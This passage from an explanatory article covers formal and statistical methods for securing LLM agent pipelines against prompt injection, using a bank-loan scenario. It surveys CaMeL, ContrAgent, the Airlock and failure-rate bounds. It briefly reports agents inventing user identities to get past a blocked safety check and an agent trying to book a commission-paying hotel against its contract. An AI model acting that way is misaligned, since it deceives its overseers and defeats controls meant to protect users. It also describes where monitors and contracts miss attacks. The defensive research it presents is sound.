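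| Exact action | The permit names one exact payment, and the payment system makes only that one | An approval of 100 counts as an approval of 1,000,000 |
| Fresh final check | Just before paying, the system checks that the permission is still valid and unused | The bank pays twice, or pays after withdrawing the permission |
| No way around | Every tool that can move money requires the same final check | A component pays through a different tool |

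Each component's contract lists what it assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, which details it must preserve and which it may change. Any change to a protected detail needs evidence that someone other than the component can check. The proof goes step by step from a valid permission. Each component either preserves the protected details or makes a justified change, so the final request is also valid. The last three conditions ensure that the actual payment matches that request.

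These conditions wouldn't prevent the stale read in which the decider approved the teacher's loan using an outdated surplus. The final check covers the bank's permission and policy, not the applicant's finances, so the payment would go through unless the corrected form led the bank to withdraw its permission.

Zheng and Yang tested their software with 32 types of fault in each of four areas, with 20 variations of each type. None of the 2,560 faults led to a harmful action, and the software completed all 700 ordinary tasks. A version that checked the approval and the exact final action, but not the link between them, allowed a harmful action for 65.6% of the faults. This supports their claim that individually sound controls can fail when combined.

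However, Zheng and Yang designed the faults to test their own conditions, and the tests didn't involve a language model. The result is therefore not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The software also depends on its trusted sources being correct. If the directory lists the wrong account, the bank will pay that account, and the record will still be complete and valid.

### Labels that spread with the data

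To stop untrusted text from gaining authority, a pipeline has to know which data is untrusted. Information-flow control tracks this with labels, which record where data came from or who may see it. Whenever a component computes something, its output gets the combined restrictions of everything it used:

label(output) = label(input₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(inputₖ),

where ⊔ means combining the restrictions. If any input is secret or untrusted, so is the output. Rules can then refer to the labels, for example by forbidding payments to account numbers that come from untrusted text.

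Anything in a language model's context may affect its output, so the output must carry the labels of everything in that context. The reader's summary is then as untrusted as the application, and so is the decider's answer. If this continues through the whole pipeline, the rules may block all useful work.

CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this by separating trusted control from untrusted data. Zheng and Yang describe it as extracting the trusted flow of control and data, and restricting leaks with capabilities, which are permissions attached to data. At the bank, an employee's request would fix the order of reading, checking and deciding. A sentence in an application could then affect the values that pass through these steps but couldn't add a payment. Microsoft's Fides, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks information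 flow during a run to stop malicious instructions and leaks.

Typed outputs restrict what untrusted text can affect. If the reader may return only a whole number for yearly income, an applicant who writes "approve this loan" can't pass that instruction to the decider through the income field. The applicant can still give a false number, so the checker must compare it with the payslips.

Zheng and Yang restrict such values further with a "typed release", a signed permission for one value from one source to fill one field. In one example, the amount on an outside invoice can enter a payment only if it is between 1 and 20,000 cents, and a release for one amount can't cover another amount in the same range. In their tests, the software completed all 300 tasks that had a valid release and requested further approval for all 200 that lacked one.

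Typed outputs are less effective at keeping secrets, because even a yes-or-no field can reveal whether an applicant is foreign. The income field is safer because a conventional program can compare it with the payslips, so the reader can't choose its value. But no program can check a field such as "Does the applicant seem reliable?" this way, and the reader's answer could depend on nationality. Someone therefore has to decide which fields may lose the restrictions that came with the application.

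### What protection costs in completed tasks

Xiao and colleagues tested a simple form of tracking on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails, calendar entries and search results contain an attacker's instructions. ContrAgent treated a value as untrusted if it came from a tool and the user hadn't mentioned it. It blocked actions aimed at untrusted targets unless the task required them. The table compares its results with published results for other defences, all with GPT-4o as the agent.

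| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% |
| A classifier that looks for attacks | 8.0% | 41.9% |
| A language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.8% | 71.8% |

The classifier stopped slightly more attacks than ContrAgent, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with the classifier. ContrAgent had an advantage because it took each task's legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A bank would have to define those targets itself. ContrAgent also matched values instead of tracking every influence, so it could lose track of information that a model had rewritten.

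Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent to recorded runs, so they couldn't see what an agent would do after a block, which can matter a great deal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and highlights one in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often invented user identities to get past a blocked check, and kept trying when that failed. That study used only two open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

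Restrictions don't have to reduce performance. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which steers the model to an allowed tool call while it is still writing the call. This raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The bank should therefore measure how many applications its pipeline handles safely and correctly, as well as how many forbidden actions it blocks.

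### What computers have checked

Zheng and Yang proved their theorem by hand, and they haven't proved that their 1,500 lines of core software follow it. Other researchers have used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes certificates for the structured calculations around a language model. For example, a certificate can prove that contradicted claims make up less than a set share of an answer. The proof depends on a model having correctly judged which claims the evidence contradicts. Koomullil compiled 22 types of certificate in Lean, with explicit assumptions.

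He also proposes a rule for combining steps. Let mᵢ be the largest change in step i's input that leaves its result acceptable, and let gⱼ be the most that step j can magnify a change. The largest change that the whole pipeline can tolerate at its start is

B = minᵢ [mᵢ / (g₁g₂…gᵢ₋₁)].

Suppose three steps can tolerate changes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the first two magnify changes by factors of 2 and 3. The pipeline can tolerate a change of at most 0.1, the smallest of 0.3, 0.4/2 and 0.6/6. The last step tolerates the largest change on its own, but it sets the limit because the earlier steps magnify whatever reaches it.

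Lean has checked the rule for two steps. The version for any number of steps is only a specification so far, as is the "assurance card" that would collect all the certificates for one answer.

Koomullil also tested certificates that check an agent's actions. In a controlled file system, the certificates blocked 67% of deliberately unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The other 33% got through because the certificates' conditions didn't cover them, and exact checking couldn't make up for missing rules, as was also the case with ContrAgent.

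*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires an agent to supply a proof before every tool call. A program called the Airlock computes what the agent has to prove and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which is usually much harder than checking it.

The main example is a travel agency's agent that may spend at most €2,000, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. The Airlock blocks the booking because the statement the agent would have to prove is false, and this check doesn't depend on why the agent wants the hotel.

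Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold throughout a run for any agent, including a malicious one, and provide a Lean version of the work. The guarantee assumes that the tools behave as described and that the agent can't act outside the Airlock. It covers one agent under one contract.

Some clauses also require a judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The parties choose an "expert" for these clauses in advance, for example a particular model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The agent can then prove that the hotel has the required rating, but this doesn't prove that the family will like it.

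### Adding up failure rates

If nobody can prove that a component meets its contract, the bank can measure how often it fails. Let Fᵢ be the event that contract i fails. For n contracts,

P(at least one fails) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ).

If each of 20 contracts fails with probability at most 0.01, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.20, the sum of the 20 limits. This is true however the failures depend on each other, because adding the probabilities counts a run once for each contract that fails in it, so the sum can only overestimate the chance. The table shows three cases in which each contract fails exactly 1% of the time.

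| How the 20 failures are related | Chance that at least one contract fails |
|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same run | 20% |
| They are independent | 18.2% |
| They always happen together | 1% |

Correlated errors make a second checker less useful, but this bound still holds because it already allows for the worst case. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent with three layers of protection. If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three work with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. The paper also gives an exact formula, but it requires knowing how often each layer works when the earlier ones have worked.

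The bound becomes useless for long chains. If 100 contracts each fail 1% of the time, the bound on the pipeline's failure rate is 100%. To keep the bound below 1% with 20 contracts, each would have to fail less than once in 2,000 runs.

Measuring such rates takes many tests. The bank needs 299 independent test runs without a failure to be 95% confident that one contract fails at most 1% of the time. To have the same confidence about all 20 contracts at once, without assuming that the tests of different contracts are independent, it needs 597 clean runs per contract. If the limit were one failure in 2,000 runs, it would need nearly 12,000 per contract.

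The tests also have to resemble real use. If the checker fails on 1% of clean scans but 5% of the blurred ones that applicants actually send, the limit for the whole chain rises from 20% to 24%. Changing another component can also raise the limit. For example, a new reader that writes shorter summaries may make an unchanged decider fail more often. If a rate applies to each call and the decider may run three times because of retries, the sum has to include its rate three times.

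Bensalem and colleagues point out that the rates have to be measured again whenever someone updates or replaces the model. The usual statistical methods also don't apply directly to an agent's steps, because each step depends on the earlier ones. The bank could instead count whole runs on separate applications, but a shared memory could make those runs depend on each other too.

Small failure rates are useful only if the contracts together imply what the auditor wants to know. In the earlier shared-budget example, two deciders can overspend together even if each keeps its own contract. ContrAgent's test for contradictions wouldn't catch this, because it checks whether all the contracts can be satisfied, not whether satisfying them is enough. Someone also has to account for every assumption. If the checker relies on payslips being genuine and no component verifies this, the bank must add the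 rate of forged payslips to the sum.

### Rules about actions and rules about meaning

Contracts cover actions more easily than the meaning of text. A program can check whether a payment exceeds $5,000, but not whether a summary describes an applicant fairly. Xiao and colleagues' contracts for τ²-bench contain only the 37 rules that a program could decide from the names, details and order of tool calls. In the AgentDojo tests, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call. Some changed only the text of the agent's reply.

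A rule about content can cover only the details someone thought to ask for, and they might not have asked for the end date of the teacher's contract.

Translating written rules into formal ones can also introduce errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Of the translations, 96.1% had a valid form but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do much better, but a checker could still find no violations because it is enforcing the wrong rule. Xiao and colleagues had people inspect their contracts before use.

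### Why many agents are harder to verify

Dantas and colleagues found no general framework for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems from separate checks of their agents. Their main search, in May 2026, predates *CONTINUITY*, and a check of that search found 11 relevant records it had missed. But *CONTINUITY* covers a chain that leads to an action, not an arbitrary network of agents. Bensalem and colleagues restrict their method to single agents and leave multi-agent systems as an open problem.

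Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations, since ten components with 100 possible states each have 10²⁰ combined states. For a single agent with a known model, some standard methods run in time polynomial in the model's size. Dantas and colleagues note that when several agents run together, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete in the size of the components. It can then be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

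It is harder still to work out what a group of agents could achieve together, such as whether a reader and a decider could always favour domestic applicants whatever the other components did. If every agent sees everything, the basic version of this question is manageable once someone has modelled the combined system. If each agent sees only part of the system and remembers all it has seen, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case because agents don't see each other's reasoning. Real agents have finite memory, so an algorithm could in principle answer the question for them, but they have far too many possible states for a computer to search.

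These results rule out a fast method that works for every system, but the bank can still prove a few exact rules about a small pipeline with fixed connections. Contracts can let it avoid searching all the combined states, but somebody has to find suitable assumptions for each component, as Dardik and Kang did by hand for their database protocol.
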